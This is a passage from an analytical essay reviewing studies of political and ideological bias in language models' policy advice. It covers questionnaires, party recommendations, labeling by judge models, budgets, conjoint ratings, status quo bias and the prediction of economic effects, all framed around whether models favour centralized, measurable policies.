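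Danish results are also mixed. *Researchers*, a 2026 University of Copenhagen news article on tests by Stephanie Brandl and colleagues, describes models whose own answers placed them at or left of the political center. When the models advised fictitious voters, they recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the center and Liberal Alliance on the right. A model's own score therefore poorly predicts even which party it will recommend, and recommending a party is much simpler than planning how to house the homeless.

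### Where the model was made

Barmettler found no sign in his questionnaire results that a model's country of origin affects its politics. Chinese and Western models fell in the same narrow region (p = 0.872 for a difference by country). He contrasted this with an earlier claim that models reflect their creators' ideology, which he summarizes as Chinese models favoring centralized governance and Western models liberal-democratic values.

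One of the two works he cites for that claim, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), is more specific. The researchers avoided questionnaires because models answer them inconsistently. Instead, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed each description to the model that had written it and asked how favorable the writer seemed toward the figure, from "very negative" to "very positive." GPT-4 separately labeled each figure with political positions from the Manifesto Project, a scheme political scientists use to code party programs. One of these labels is support for centralization, which makes the study one of the few to record anything about centralization separately from left and right.

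Buyl and colleagues report differences involving centralization in four comparisons. Models answering in Russian described figures labeled with centralization more favorably than models answering in other languages did. Models built in Arab countries also described these figures more favorably than models built elsewhere did. Among American models answering in English, xAI's Grok was relatively favorable to figures associated with centralized authority. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Baidu's was relatively favorable to figures associated with centralized planning. The paper does not report that Chinese models as a group favored such figures.

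These comparisons show only that one group of models rated centralizers more favorably than another group did, so every group could still have rated them unfavorably. The ratings are also of people, each of whom has many labels. In Russian, the models also favored figures labeled as supporting nationalization and as sympathetic to Russia or the Soviet Union. A favorable description of a Soviet leader would raise the scores for both of those labels and for centralization, regardless of how the model would advise a mayor about shelters. The models came out between March 2023 and November 2024, so they are now well out of date.

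The two studies conflict less than Barmettler's framing suggests. He gave Smartvote to the models only in German, while Buyl and colleagues found some of their clearest differences between languages. He tested models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel but none from Russia or the Arab countries, and the Arab models stood out most in the other study. The studies also covered different subjects. Barmettler's included Swiss domestic policies such as a minimum wage, while in Buyl and colleagues' study, American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese disagreed most about Hong Kong opposition politicians, Chinese human rights activists, and Soviet and North Korean leaders. A developer's country may affect what a model writes about critics and rivals of that country's government without affecting what it writes about housing. Bladon (2026), in *It's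 the humans, not the data*, attributes geopolitical bias to post-training and finds that the language of the prompt amplifies it, which would fit both sets of results.

### Left, right and the level of government

None of the Political Compass's 62 propositions is about which level of government should decide something. Barmettler reports no score for federalism or local autonomy either, though Switzerland's cantons have wide powers. His closest policy category is "democracy and media," one of four in which the models did not score significantly to the left.

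Two Swiss proposals show why a left-right score can't measure a preference for centralization. A national minimum wage, a left-wing policy, would set one floor for the whole country, although several cantons have made their own rules. In March 2021, Swiss voters approved a ban on face coverings, a proposal from the right that also replaced separate cantonal rules with a national one. A model would get the same left-right score for answering yes to both, favoring centralization, as for answering no to both, favoring cantonal rules, because its left-wing and right-wing answers would cancel out either way. The centrist voting that Barmettler found is therefore compatible with a preference for centralization, a preference against it, or none.

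The compass's economic axis measures preference for state or market, not for a level of government. Its social axis seems more relevant, since the authoritarian end is supposed to stand for a strong state. Debevc and colleagues told their models to answer as an authoritarian leftist, the role that most resembles Scott's planners. Excluding the smallest model, 74% of the economic answers moved left as instructed, but only 48% of the social answers moved in the authoritarian direction, about what chance would give. This doesn't necessarily show resistance to central control, because many of the social propositions concern things like punishment. One model in this role rejected "an eye for an eye" in favor of rehabilitation, and a planner who wants to monitor every city with the same metrics could easily agree.

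One proposition, that a one-party state is more efficient, does concern concentrated power, but the models' answers to it were unstable. When Debevc and colleagues told the models to accept each statement's premise without applying a safety filter, average agreement with this one rose by 1.22 points on a four-point scale. Authoritarianism is also different from centralization. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) treats the contrast between democracy and authoritarianism as a separate dimension of political bias. A country can have a powerful national government with free elections, as France does, or a dictator who lets local strongmen run the provinces.

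Barmettler's published ballot data could still provide a direct measure of whether models favor centralization. Someone could mark which of the 48 proposals would move a decision from the cantons to the national government, then check whether models approve those proposals more often than others from the same side of politics. Grok and Mistral would add little to this comparison because, in German, they reject nearly every proposal, including ones that would give the cantons more power.

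## Policy recommendations in the models' own words

Officials usually ask a model an open question and read several paragraphs of advice. Researchers measure this kind of advice by content coding, which means putting the same open questions to several models and labeling each answer by a scheme fixed in advance. For the mayor's question, a simple scheme might record who is supposed to act, so that "the city should open more shelters" counts as government and "churches should share their spare rooms" counts as community. Usually at least two people label the same answers separately, and if they often disagree, the labels are too vague to use. The counts also miss any distinction the scheme leaves out, such as the difference between a town council and a national ministry when both are labeled "government".

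### Left-leaning recommendations

Rozado collected policy recommendations for the United States from 20 chat models, six base models (pretrained but not post-trained) and two models he had trained on politically slanted text, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. A typical prompt was "Discuss ways in which the U.S. could refine its policies concerning," followed by one of 27 topics, such as housing or immigration. Each model wrote 30 answers on each topic, or 810 in all. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled every answer left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the study.

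All 20 chat models gave predominantly left-leaning recommendations. The base models' recommendations were mostly left-leaning too, but the tilt was generally milder. This difference may be partly an artifact, because base models often write incoherently, and incoherent answers would pull a model's average toward the center whichever way its coherent answers lean. Rozado's *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective* had earlier used the same method with 24 models and 20 topics. In that study, GPT-4o-mini labeled more than 80% of the recommendations left-leaning for both the European Union and the United Kingdom.

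The European study also lists the words that models used most. On housing, the chat models favored terms such as "social housing" and "rent control," while RightwingGPT favored "developers," "supply" and "new housing." The chat models' terms show a fairly clear preference for the state over the market, but not for national government over cities.

The prompt may produce some of this preference. One reader of the European study objected that left-wing people tell governments what to do more often than right-wing people do, so a request for policy recommendations elicits the kind of text left-leaning organizations write. The American prompt is more leading because it names the country as the actor, which steers the answer toward national policy, and its verb, "refine," suggests modest changes to what already exists. A model that answered with a national program would only be following instructions.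 To find out what the model prefers, a researcher would have to ask how to reduce homelessness in a particular place without mentioning policy or saying who should act.

One of Rozado's topics was states' rights, meaning the powers of US states relative to the national government. He labeled the answers only as left, center or right, but he put them online, so someone could relabel them by level of government.

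### When one model labels another

GPT-4o-mini comes from the same industry as the models it was labeling and learned from much the same kind of text, so it may share their slant. That could distort the count of left-leaning advice. The count will be too low if GPT-4o-mini treats left-of-center views as normal and labels some left-leaning advice centrist, or too high if it treats any approving mention of health care or equality as left-wing.

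The available evidence suggests that the count is more likely too high than too low. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three models (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to score political texts from −100 (fully right-wing) to 100 (fully left-wing). As a check, the models also scored a clearly left-wing text, a clearly right-wing text and a balanced text, which averaged 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5 respectively. The models easily told left from right, but all three placed the balanced text left of center by about the same amount. In the main political role-play experiment, seven of the eight tested models averaged between 25 and 39. If the balanced text really was balanced, this leftward shift could account for roughly half of those scores, though a single text is weak grounds for a correction.

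*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's labels for news articles with those of experts at AllSides, an organization that rates the political leaning of news. The model's macro-F1 score was 50 out of 100, rising to 72 after further training on the experts' labels. For each label, this score combines the share of articles with that label that the model finds and how often the model is right when it uses the label, then averages the results over the three labels.

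Chatterjee then used 9,830 articles to estimate how much an article's tone affects its label. All the annotators, human and machine, tended to place articles further left when they were more positive about health care, and further right when they were more positive about Donald Trump. But models without the extra training generally reacted two to three times as strongly as the experts. A recommendation to expand health coverage is positive about health care, so GPT-4o-mini might call it left-leaning when an expert would call it centrist. The size of the effect may be different for policy advice, because Chatterjee studied news articles and used another model, Llama 3.3, to measure their tone. Still, her results are a reason to trust the direction of Rozado's finding more than its figure of 80%.

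Human judges are also an imperfect standard. In a small test in *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025), three human judges agreed with one another on left, center or right only 64% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 60% of the time. On answers about policy, *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between the average score of three model judges and that of three human volunteers. This level of agreement is good enough to compare large groups of answers, but many individual labels will be wrong.

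Researchers can check whether their results depend on which model does the labeling. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, used Claude as the judge and tested no Anthropic models, so that Claude never graded its own family. The researchers also rescored everything with a model from another family, hid the countries' identities, and had two people rate 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores. Their main conclusions held up. Rozado's labeler graded models from its own family, including GPT-4o, and he justified using it by citing evidence that leading models label text about as well as people do.

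One measurement in Rozado's study doesn't rely on a labeling model. From speeches in Congress between 2010 and 2022, he took 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats used much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence," and 1,000 that Republicans used much more, such as "balanced budget." All 20 chat models used language closer to the Democrats'. The method works reasonably well on newspapers, where its results had a correlation of 0.80 with AllSides ratings. But Rozado acknowledges that it may be tilted toward Democrats, because their phrases, such as "health insurance," could be more common in everyday English. Even RightwingGPT's language was only slightly closer to the Republicans'.

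Human readers provide a better check, because a slant they perceive is hard to attribute to a labeling model. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. According to Khetan and Khetan, the study surveyed more than 10,000 Americans and found a significant slant in nearly all of the 24 models tested. The Stanford researchers also found that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral.

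### Who acts in environmental advice

An early study of environmental advice bears more directly on whether models favor centralized, measurable policies. Hamish van der Ven, who studies sustainable business at the University of British Columbia, and his colleagues published *Does artificial intelligence bias perceptions of environmental challenges?* in Environmental Research Letters. According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), they wrote 14 prompts about the evidence for environmental problems, their causes and consequences, and possible solutions. Three researchers separately put the prompts to ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude Instant and Claude 2 for each of nine problems, from climate change to soil erosion, producing 1,512 answers. They coded the answers for biases identified in earlier research and counted how often particular words appeared. Developers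 have long since replaced all four chatbots.

When the chatbots discussed solutions, they emphasized governments and public policy and rarely mentioned businesses or investors. They mostly proposed incremental steps, and van der Ven was surprised by how often they recommended public awareness and education. They relied mainly on quantitative findings from Western science and gave little space to local and Indigenous knowledge. They often mentioned Indigenous peoples as especially vulnerable, so the advice presented these communities more as victims than as sources of knowledge about managing forests or fisheries.

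These results bear directly on only one of the claim's four parts, who acts, and there the chatbots favored the state over the market. But the word counts came from questions about who causes a problem and who is most responsible for it, and someone can blame a government for deforestation and still want villagers to run the forest. The reported results also don't separate national from local government, so they don't show which level the chatbots favored.

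The study records what kind of evidence the chatbots cited, not whether the policies they recommended had countable aims. Public awareness campaigns fit the claim poorly, since they compel nobody and their results are hard to count. The findings also don't show whether anyone could revise the measures later. A small, incremental policy such as a bottle deposit may still be permanent if nobody reviews it.

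The neglect of local knowledge is the most suggestive result, and we would expect it if models have learned little about practices that people seldom write down. But the models may have learned more about these practices than their answers showed. The prompts also asked about worldwide problems, so local practices were unlikely answers. A question about a particular fishery would have been a stricter test of whether the models neglect local knowledge.

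Van der Ven and his colleagues also judged the answers by a standard that many people would reject. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven faults the chatbots for avoiding radical solutions, such as dismantling colonialism or rethinking infinite economic growth, and argues that cautious steps are far too slow to avert environmental crises. A reader who thinks that growth pays for clean technology would consider that omission good judgment. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott advises planners to take small steps and prefer those they can undo. By his standard, a chatbot that proposes modest changes is less high modernist than one that proposes to redesign the economy. The study also gives no figure for how often a well-informed person would name governments in reply to the same prompts, so the chatbots' emphasis on government may reflect a bias or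 accurately describe who regulates pollution.

More recent work suggests that newer models also propose a narrow range of solutions. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) classified the solutions that models proposed for climate change and found that post-training made renewable energy almost 50 times more likely to appear, while nuclear power, socio-political changes and alternative economic arrangements became less prominent. The researchers also applied the method to poverty and homelessness. They warn that models under-report systemic solutions to these problems, such as reforming the rules for landlords, but say this area needs more study.

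A model may therefore leave out options the mayor ought to consider, but not all of them are local. Wind turbines can belong to a village cooperative or a national utility. National or state legislatures often write landlord-tenant law, so advice that omits it could be less centralized.

### Numerical targets and national platforms

Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, came closer to coding advice by its policy instruments. They removed the policy recommendations from ten papers published in a Chinese social security journal in 2024, and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write new ones from the rest of each paper. Three experts ranked and commented on the models' versions and the original without knowing which was which. The researchers then labeled the comments and counted them. One label for strengths was clear quantitative objectives. Labels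 for weaknesses included one-size-fits-all advice, advice that was hard to implement at the grassroots, and a lack of policy tools, which covered relying too much on laws or central funds.

DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o ranked last on nine. The experts credited DeepSeek-R1 with clear quantitative objectives more often than they credited the human researchers, who were slightly weak in this area. The experts also found DeepSeek-R1's proposals costlier, riskier and harder to implement, and GPT-4o's proposals vaguer and harder to carry out at the grassroots level.

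This is some evidence that only one of the two models leans more toward measurable policies than published human advice does. The formatting may have exaggerated the difference. Ke and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 condense the human researchers' paragraphs into bullet points to hide who had written what. A separate group of people checked that the bullet points kept the meaning, but condensing could still have removed some detail from the human versions.

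DeepSeek-R1's advice on insuring delivery riders is an example of a centralized, measurable answer. Under its plan, delivery companies would connect to a national platform that automatically deducts social security contributions, and officials would monitor the payments in real time. Companies would receive compliance ratings, and riders would earn points toward school places and public housing by paying their contributions. The human researchers put more weight on extending local experiments and on flexible supervision. DeepSeek-R1's plan also included a three-stage timetable spanning more than five years, but a timetable doesn't make a policy adaptive unless it specifies which results would change the plan. Some parts of the plan were not centralizing, such as letting riders choose a single type of insurance and use self-service terminals at their depots.

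In advice on caring for disabled elderly people, the contrast was reversed. The human researchers called for full coverage of long-term care insurance, payments standardized by level of disability, and regional health data platforms. GPT-4o suggested a pilot of long-term care insurance, community care stations, and support centers for families. By the standards in the mayor's example, GPT-4o's plan was more local and easier to revise than the researchers' plan, and the experts ranked it last. Ke and colleagues chose these two cases to illustrate the models' strengths and weaknesses, so we can't tell from them how often either pattern occurs.

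## Choices and budgets under controlled conditions

When a model writes several paragraphs of advice, it is hard to tell how much the topic, the wording of the question and the description of the options each contributed. A controlled experiment changes one of these at a time and keeps the rest the same, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from that change. These experiments are less realistic, since the model usually has to pick an option, give a rating or fill in a table. Researchers have run such experiments on business strategy, social spending, economic policy and climate-related policy. Only the business experiment asked models directly about centralization.

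### Seven business dilemmas

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in the Harvard Business Review article *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, gave seven leading models seven business dilemmas. One was whether to centralize or decentralize. The others included whether to plan for the short or long term, sell a distinctive product or a cheap standard one, and use technology to replace workers ("automation") or help them ("augmentation"). Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the models included GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that the researchers ran about 15,000 simulations. They varied the company, from a start-up to a conglomerate, and the prompt, from an open question to a request for pros and cons.

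The models mostly chose the same options regardless of the company, even though a start-up and a conglomerate often need different advice. They favored distinctive products, augmentation and the long term. They differed noticeably from one another only on whether to explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths. ChatGPT tended to favor exploring, while other models leaned more toward exploiting. Describing the company in more detail weakened the models' preferences only modestly.

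Romasanta and colleagues attribute this to the connotations of words. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, they argue that current business writing presents "differentiation," "augmentation" and "collaboration" favorably and "commodification" and "hierarchy" unfavorably, and that models reproduce those associations. Romasanta and colleagues call the resulting advice "trendslop."

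The article's abstract does not list centralization among the three main preferences. If the researchers' explanation is right, we would expect models to favor decentralization in companies, because the word "hierarchy" has a bad reputation. That is only a prediction, but it goes against the suspicion that models favor central control.

The explanation is plausible but hard to separate from a simpler one. Long-term planning may sound good because it usually is good, in which case a model that recommends it to nearly everybody will usually be right. Uniform answers show that the models made little use of the details, but measuring how often the advice was wrong would require knowing the better choice for each company. Researchers could test the role of wording by describing the same arrangement in flattering and unflattering terms, such as "trusting each branch to set its own rules" and "leaving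 each branch to fend for itself."

Models probably also neglect detail when they advise governments. If a model gives much the same advice to a start-up and a conglomerate, it may also give much the same advice to a city of 20,000 and a city of two million. Its preferences may not carry over, because officials use different words. In government, centralization can be called "national standards," "coordination" or "equal access," and decentralization can be called "community empowerment" or "fragmentation." If models follow the associations of words, a ministry that asks how to end fragmentation and a mayor who asks how to empower neighborhoods could get opposite advice about the same shelters, even if the model ignored who was asking.

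Decentralizing a company also differs from decentralizing a government. A company can later overrule or dismiss the managers it gives authority to. A national government often can't dismiss a mayor, and a constitution may set out the city's powers. A company can also compare its branches' profits, an imperfect measure, while two shelter systems may have different goals.

### Recommending both options

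In the business experiment, ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing one. The University of Duisburg-Essen calls this the "hybrid trap" and says it is common when the model isn't forced to choose. For example, a model might tell a company to offer a distinctive product and also to have the lowest costs. Strategy scholars consider this risky because it makes the company's priorities unclear.

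Mixtures of central and local control are easier to defend in public policy. A national government can raise money more easily than a neighborhood, but the neighborhood may know better how to spend it, so national funding for locally run shelters is reasonable. But a mixture is only a decision if it specifies who prevails when its parts conflict. Suppose a national framework requires every city to halve its count of people sleeping outdoors, and a neighborhood group wants to spend its share on preventing evictions, which will help in later years but hardly change this year's count. The mayor can't tell from "a national framework with local flexibility" whether the group may do that.

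This habit also causes trouble for researchers. If they let a model choose both options, most answers may be mixtures, and the details could hide a real preference. Asking for a budget partly solves this, because the model can still mix the options but has to state the proportions.

### Social budgets for Spain and Germany

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) had four models divide national social budgets of $390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4, all well behind today's best. For each of the prompt's 72 spending categories, grouped into twelve areas, the model had to give a percentage, an amount of money and a short justification. The prompt also described each country's problems. Spain's included youth unemployment of about 28%, a housing crisis and an aging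 population, and Germany's included aging, housing shortages in large cities and the integration of more than two million refugees. Each model produced six budgets per country, 48 in total.

The researchers compared the results with approximate shares of actual social spending from Eurostat and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The table shows the five areas for which they report a comparison. The even-split column shows what each area would receive if a model gave all 72 categories the same amount, regardless of need.

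| Area | Even split | Average of the four models | Approximate actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 6.9% | 15.3% | 40–45% |
| Health | 15.3% | 18.6% | 25–30% |
| Employment | 9.7% | 11.2% | 5–6% |
| Children and family | 8.3% | 5.9% | 8–10% |
| Housing | 9.7% | 8.7% | 1–3% |

The models gave pensions about a third of their actual budget share and housing more than four times its share. The averages for Germany were similar, at 14.1% for pensions and 8.2% for housing. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that models reflect public debate, in which the housing crisis and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions, although pensions cost far more.

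The layout of the list could also explain much of the pattern. It had seven categories for housing but only five for pensions and older people, so an even split across categories would give housing more money. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9% in Spain and 8.0% in Germany, not far from the 6.9% they would get from an even split. Claude gave pensions 25.6% in Spain, so it clearly wasn't splitting the money evenly. The researchers used only one list, so they couldn't separate the effect of public debate from that of the layout. Repeating the experiment with ten categories for pensions and two for housing could separate them.

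If the layout is the cause, the budgets are an example of the problem Scott described. How an office classifies its spending would affect how much it spends on each thing, and an official could raise the pension budget by splitting one line into two, without any new information about pensioners.

Some of the gaps are also smaller than they look. The reference figures cover only five of the areas the models had to fund. The other seven, which include education, justice and the environment, received about 40% of the models' money. If we count only the five covered areas, the models gave health 31%, compared with an actual 32%, and both figures for children and family are about 10%. Pensions are still far below their actual share, at 26% compared with 49%, and housing is further from its actual share than before.

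Actual spending isn't a standard for good advice either. Much pension money goes to people who earned a legal right to it through decades of contributions, and a government can't cut it by two-thirds in one budget. A plan for extra money might reasonably favor housing, but the prompt described the whole social budget, so a competent adviser should have noticed that the plan would leave millions of retired people without most of their income.

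GPT-4o and DeepSeek each produced almost the same budget for Spain and Germany, even though the prompts described different problems. Claude made the largest adjustment, giving pensions more than health in Spain but cutting pensions to 19.7% and raising health from 22.4% to 25.7% in Germany. Grok raised migration from 3.4% in Spain to 4.8% in Germany. The near-identical budgets give only weak support to the worry of Farrell and colleagues that models make societies more uniform, because Spain and Germany also divide their actual social spending in similar ways.

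Each model's answers also varied when the request stayed the same. Across six identical requests, DeepSeek allocated from 7% to 24% of Spain's budget to health, so a ministry that asked once could get a plan with three times the health spending it would have got by asking again. The reported differences between models are also less certain than they seem. The researchers used a test whose statistic can't exceed 23 for 24 budgets, yet they report values as high as 49.5. They appear to have counted every category in a budget as a separate observation, which overstates the evidence because categories in one budget compete for the same money.

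The budgets offer only weak evidence that models favor measurable policies. GPT-4o used the word "billion" about 400 times per country, or nearly once for each category in each budget, and typically justified spending by its size. Claude and DeepSeek wrote more about "support," "programs" and "care." GPT-4o may have a stronger preference for figures, but the prompt required an amount for every category, so it may simply have repeated that amount in the justification.

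Every budget was national, so the budgets don't show whether models prefer national or local control. Community and civic life received only a few percent, but this doesn't establish a preference for national control, because money in other categories could also fund local services, such as a city-run care home.

### The outcomes of economic policy

A budget shows where a model puts money, but not which results would make a policy worth adopting. Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, studied this with a conjoint experiment, a method from opinion research in which people rate many invented cases whose features vary independently. The experiment used five policies: a fiscal stimulus (a package meant to boost the economy), an interest-rate decision, freer trade, a tax reform and a reform of regulations. Each policy came with two-year projections for seven outcomes, and each projection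 had a higher and a lower version. This gave 2⁷, or 128, combinations per policy and 640 scenarios in total.

GPT-4o-mini played the responsible minister or central bank governor and rated each scenario 100 times, from 0 for "definitely reject" to 100 for "definitely adopt." Chupilkin then fitted the 64,000 ratings with a linear equation:

rating = constant for the policy + b₁ × growth + b₂ × inequality + … + b₇ × financial risk + error

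Each outcome is coded 1 in its higher version and 0 in its lower version, so b₁ is the number of points higher growth adds to the rating. Since every combination appears equally often, b₁ equals the average rating with higher growth minus the average rating with lower growth.

Higher unemployment lowered the rating by 15.9 points, more environmental harm by 14.5, higher inequality by 14.3 and a greater risk to financial stability by 12.7. Public debt and inflation had smaller effects, of 9.0 and 7.1 points. Higher growth raised the rating by only 2.9 points. The effects depended somewhat on the policy. Higher inflation lowered the rating of an interest-rate decision by 12.9 points but lowered the ratings of the other four policies by less than 6. This makes sense, because controlling inflation is a central bank's job.

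Chupilkin also gave the fiscal stimulus scenarios to GPT-4o, two Claude models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Unemployment had the largest effect on all four, but the effect ranged from 12 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are all old now, and current ones may weigh the factors differently.

Chupilkin describes the pattern as left of center, but part of it may come from the projections. Growth was above the International Monetary Fund's forecast in both versions, by half a percentage point in the lower one and two points in the higher one, while inequality either rose or fell. Both growth outcomes were therefore good, whereas one of the inequality outcomes was bad. A conservative economist might also have given growth less weight under those conditions. Financial stability, which had nearly as much effect as inequality, isn't a particularly left-wing concern.

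The results are more informative about measurability, although Chupilkin wasn't studying it. The projections for debt and inflation had exact figures, such as inflation of 5% instead of about 2%. Those for the environment and financial stability had no figures, only emissions and pollution rising or falling, and banks becoming more likely to come under stress or remaining stable. If models gave extra weight to projections with figures, debt and inflation should have had an advantage, but the projections without figures had more effect. This is weak evidence, since a model might take "pollution increases" to mean a large increase.

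Even so, national agencies monitor all seven outcomes. No scenario included an outcome such as tenants' trust in the housing office, so the experiment can't show how a model would weigh a benefit that nobody measures against one that appears in official statistics, which is the choice that matters most for the mayor.

### Existing plans and new ones

The budget and economic experiments gave the models no information about which policies were already in place. In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested whether that information changes a model's advice. A status quo preference means favoring an arrangement because it already exists.

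ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a pair of prompts. In one, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. In the other, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. The same chatbot advises keeping it. The effects on birds and emissions are the same in both prompts, so if the pause is worth the lost savings, the chatbot should support it in both.

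The researchers wrote 24 scenarios by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two phrasings. They ran each scenario with every whole-number trade-off from 1% to 100%, once describing the plan as new and once as existing. They gave the resulting 4,800 prompts to six chatbots, which produced 28,800 answers. Another model sorted the answers into proceed, backtrack or unclear, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. The chatbots supported existing plans about 70% of the time and new ones about 34% of the time. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

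The paper also reports an odds ratio of 7.5, which doesn't follow directly from those two averages. The odds of support are the probability of support divided by the probability of no support. They were 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, for existing plans and 0.34/0.66, or 0.52, for new ones, a ratio of about 4.5.

The most likely reason for the higher figure is that the researchers estimated the ratio with a statistical model that allows for differences between prompts. Suppose the odds of support are 7.5 times higher for an existing plan than for a new one in every dilemma, but some plans are much more popular than others. Support might rise from 56.5% for a new plan to 90.7% for an existing one in half the dilemmas, and from 11.5% to 49.4% in the other half. Average support would then rise from 34% to 70%, which gives an odds ratio of only 4.5. Popularity probably did vary a lot here, because the trade-offs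 ranged from 1% to 100%. Leaving out the unclear answers would also raise the ratio.

Models supported existing plans about twice as often as new ones. Neither of the ratios above means that they were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course than changing, which is the wording of a subheading in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026). The effect is still large for a change that shouldn't matter much, and it was fairly consistent across chatbots, with differences between them accounting for only 6.2% of the variation. All 28,800 answers come from four topics, so the evidence covers fewer situations than that number suggests.

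The effect was clearest in policy. ScholarPeer reports no strong sign of it in advice on recipes or home heating. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers treat this result as tentative. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where they are very common, than to users in Canada. The models therefore use some knowledge of local conditions, but in both countries they recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them.

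A tendency to say no could produce some of the same results. In the turbine example, the chatbot in effect answered no to both questions, as would a program that rejected every proposal. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments with moral dilemmas in which models tended to answer no however the question was worded, a bias that people didn't share, and preferred inaction more strongly than people did. This tendency could explain support for existing plans only when the prompt asks whether to repeal them. If the prompt asks whether to continue a plan, a tendency to say no would reduce support for it, but the University of Waterloo describes the models as saying yes to existing plans 70% of the time. Asking about every existing plan in both ways would show whether the tendency explains the results. It could also explain the no votes that Grok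 and Mistral cast on Swiss ballots.

People also favor the status quo. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) reports an Irish experiment in which a nationally representative sample evaluated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Participants who read that the layout was planned rated it lower than those who read that it was already in place. This difference in description affected ratings more than whether participants were cyclists or regular drivers. Models may have learned the preference from what people write. The Irish and Waterloo experiments used different questions, so they don't show whether the preference is stronger in models than in people.

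Some preference for existing policies is sensible because change costs money and people have often arranged their lives around the current rules. Wynes and colleagues note that favoring the status quo may be good in areas such as proven medical advice, but argue that it is harmful on climate, where current arrangements produce high emissions. A good adviser would state and weigh the expense and disruption of changing, so that the mayor could judge whether they were large enough to matter.

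The preference seems to depend heavily on what the prompt says already exists. When Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán's prompts didn't mention current spending, the models' budgets differed drastically from it and gave pensions about a third of what they really get. A model may therefore advise keeping a small program because the user mentioned it and cutting a huge one that the user left out.

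A model with a status quo preference would tend to favor keeping a program under its current control, whether central or local. If neighborhoods run the mayor's shelters now, it would tend to advise against transferring them to a national ministry, and two years after a transfer, it would tend to advise against giving them back. A researcher would therefore find that models favor central control if all the questions were about existing national programs, and the opposite if they were all about existing local ones.

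The preference is a more direct problem for adaptive policy. Under the neighborhood plan, the groups meet every six months to review existing programs and drop any that are failing. If they ask a model whether to continue each one, its answers may favor keeping them all. The Waterloo prompts described trade-offs instead of failing programs, so clear evidence of failure might overcome this preference. Wynes suggests asking the model to make the case for doing something new. The groups could also decide in advance what result would end a program, such as fewer than a third of the people it housed still being indoors after a year, and then ask only whether that had happened.

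## Predicting economic effects that researchers have measured

Chupilkin's models gave unemployment more weight than growth, but that ranking can't be marked wrong, because two people who agree on all the facts may still rank those outcomes differently. A prediction can be checked against a measured result. If a model predicts that a higher minimum wage reduced employment in a particular state, and the study of that state found that it didn't, the prediction is wrong. With enough such questions, researchers can see whether the errors more often favor one side of a political disagreement.

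Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 20 models in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*. The test matters to the mayor because advice depends on predictions. A model that overestimates how many people a rent subsidy keeps housed will recommend the subsidy too often, whatever its values are.

### From published papers to test questions

Much the same team had already built the dataset for *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025). They started with working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization, that were later published in one of eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini went through each paper three times and listed its pairs of causes and effects, and the researchers kept the pairs that turned up at least twice. Three models then scored every finding for quality, and the researchers dropped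 the 27.3% that scored too low, which left 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers.

Each finding has a treatment, an outcome, a paragraph about the setting, and the result the paper reported, which is positive, negative, mixed, or not statistically significant. In one example, the treatment is a minimum wage increase from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession. The tested model reads everything except the result and has to predict it. Three economics professors reviewed a sample and approved 86.6% of the findings that had passed the quality filter, so some of the "correct" answers are probably wrong or badly described.

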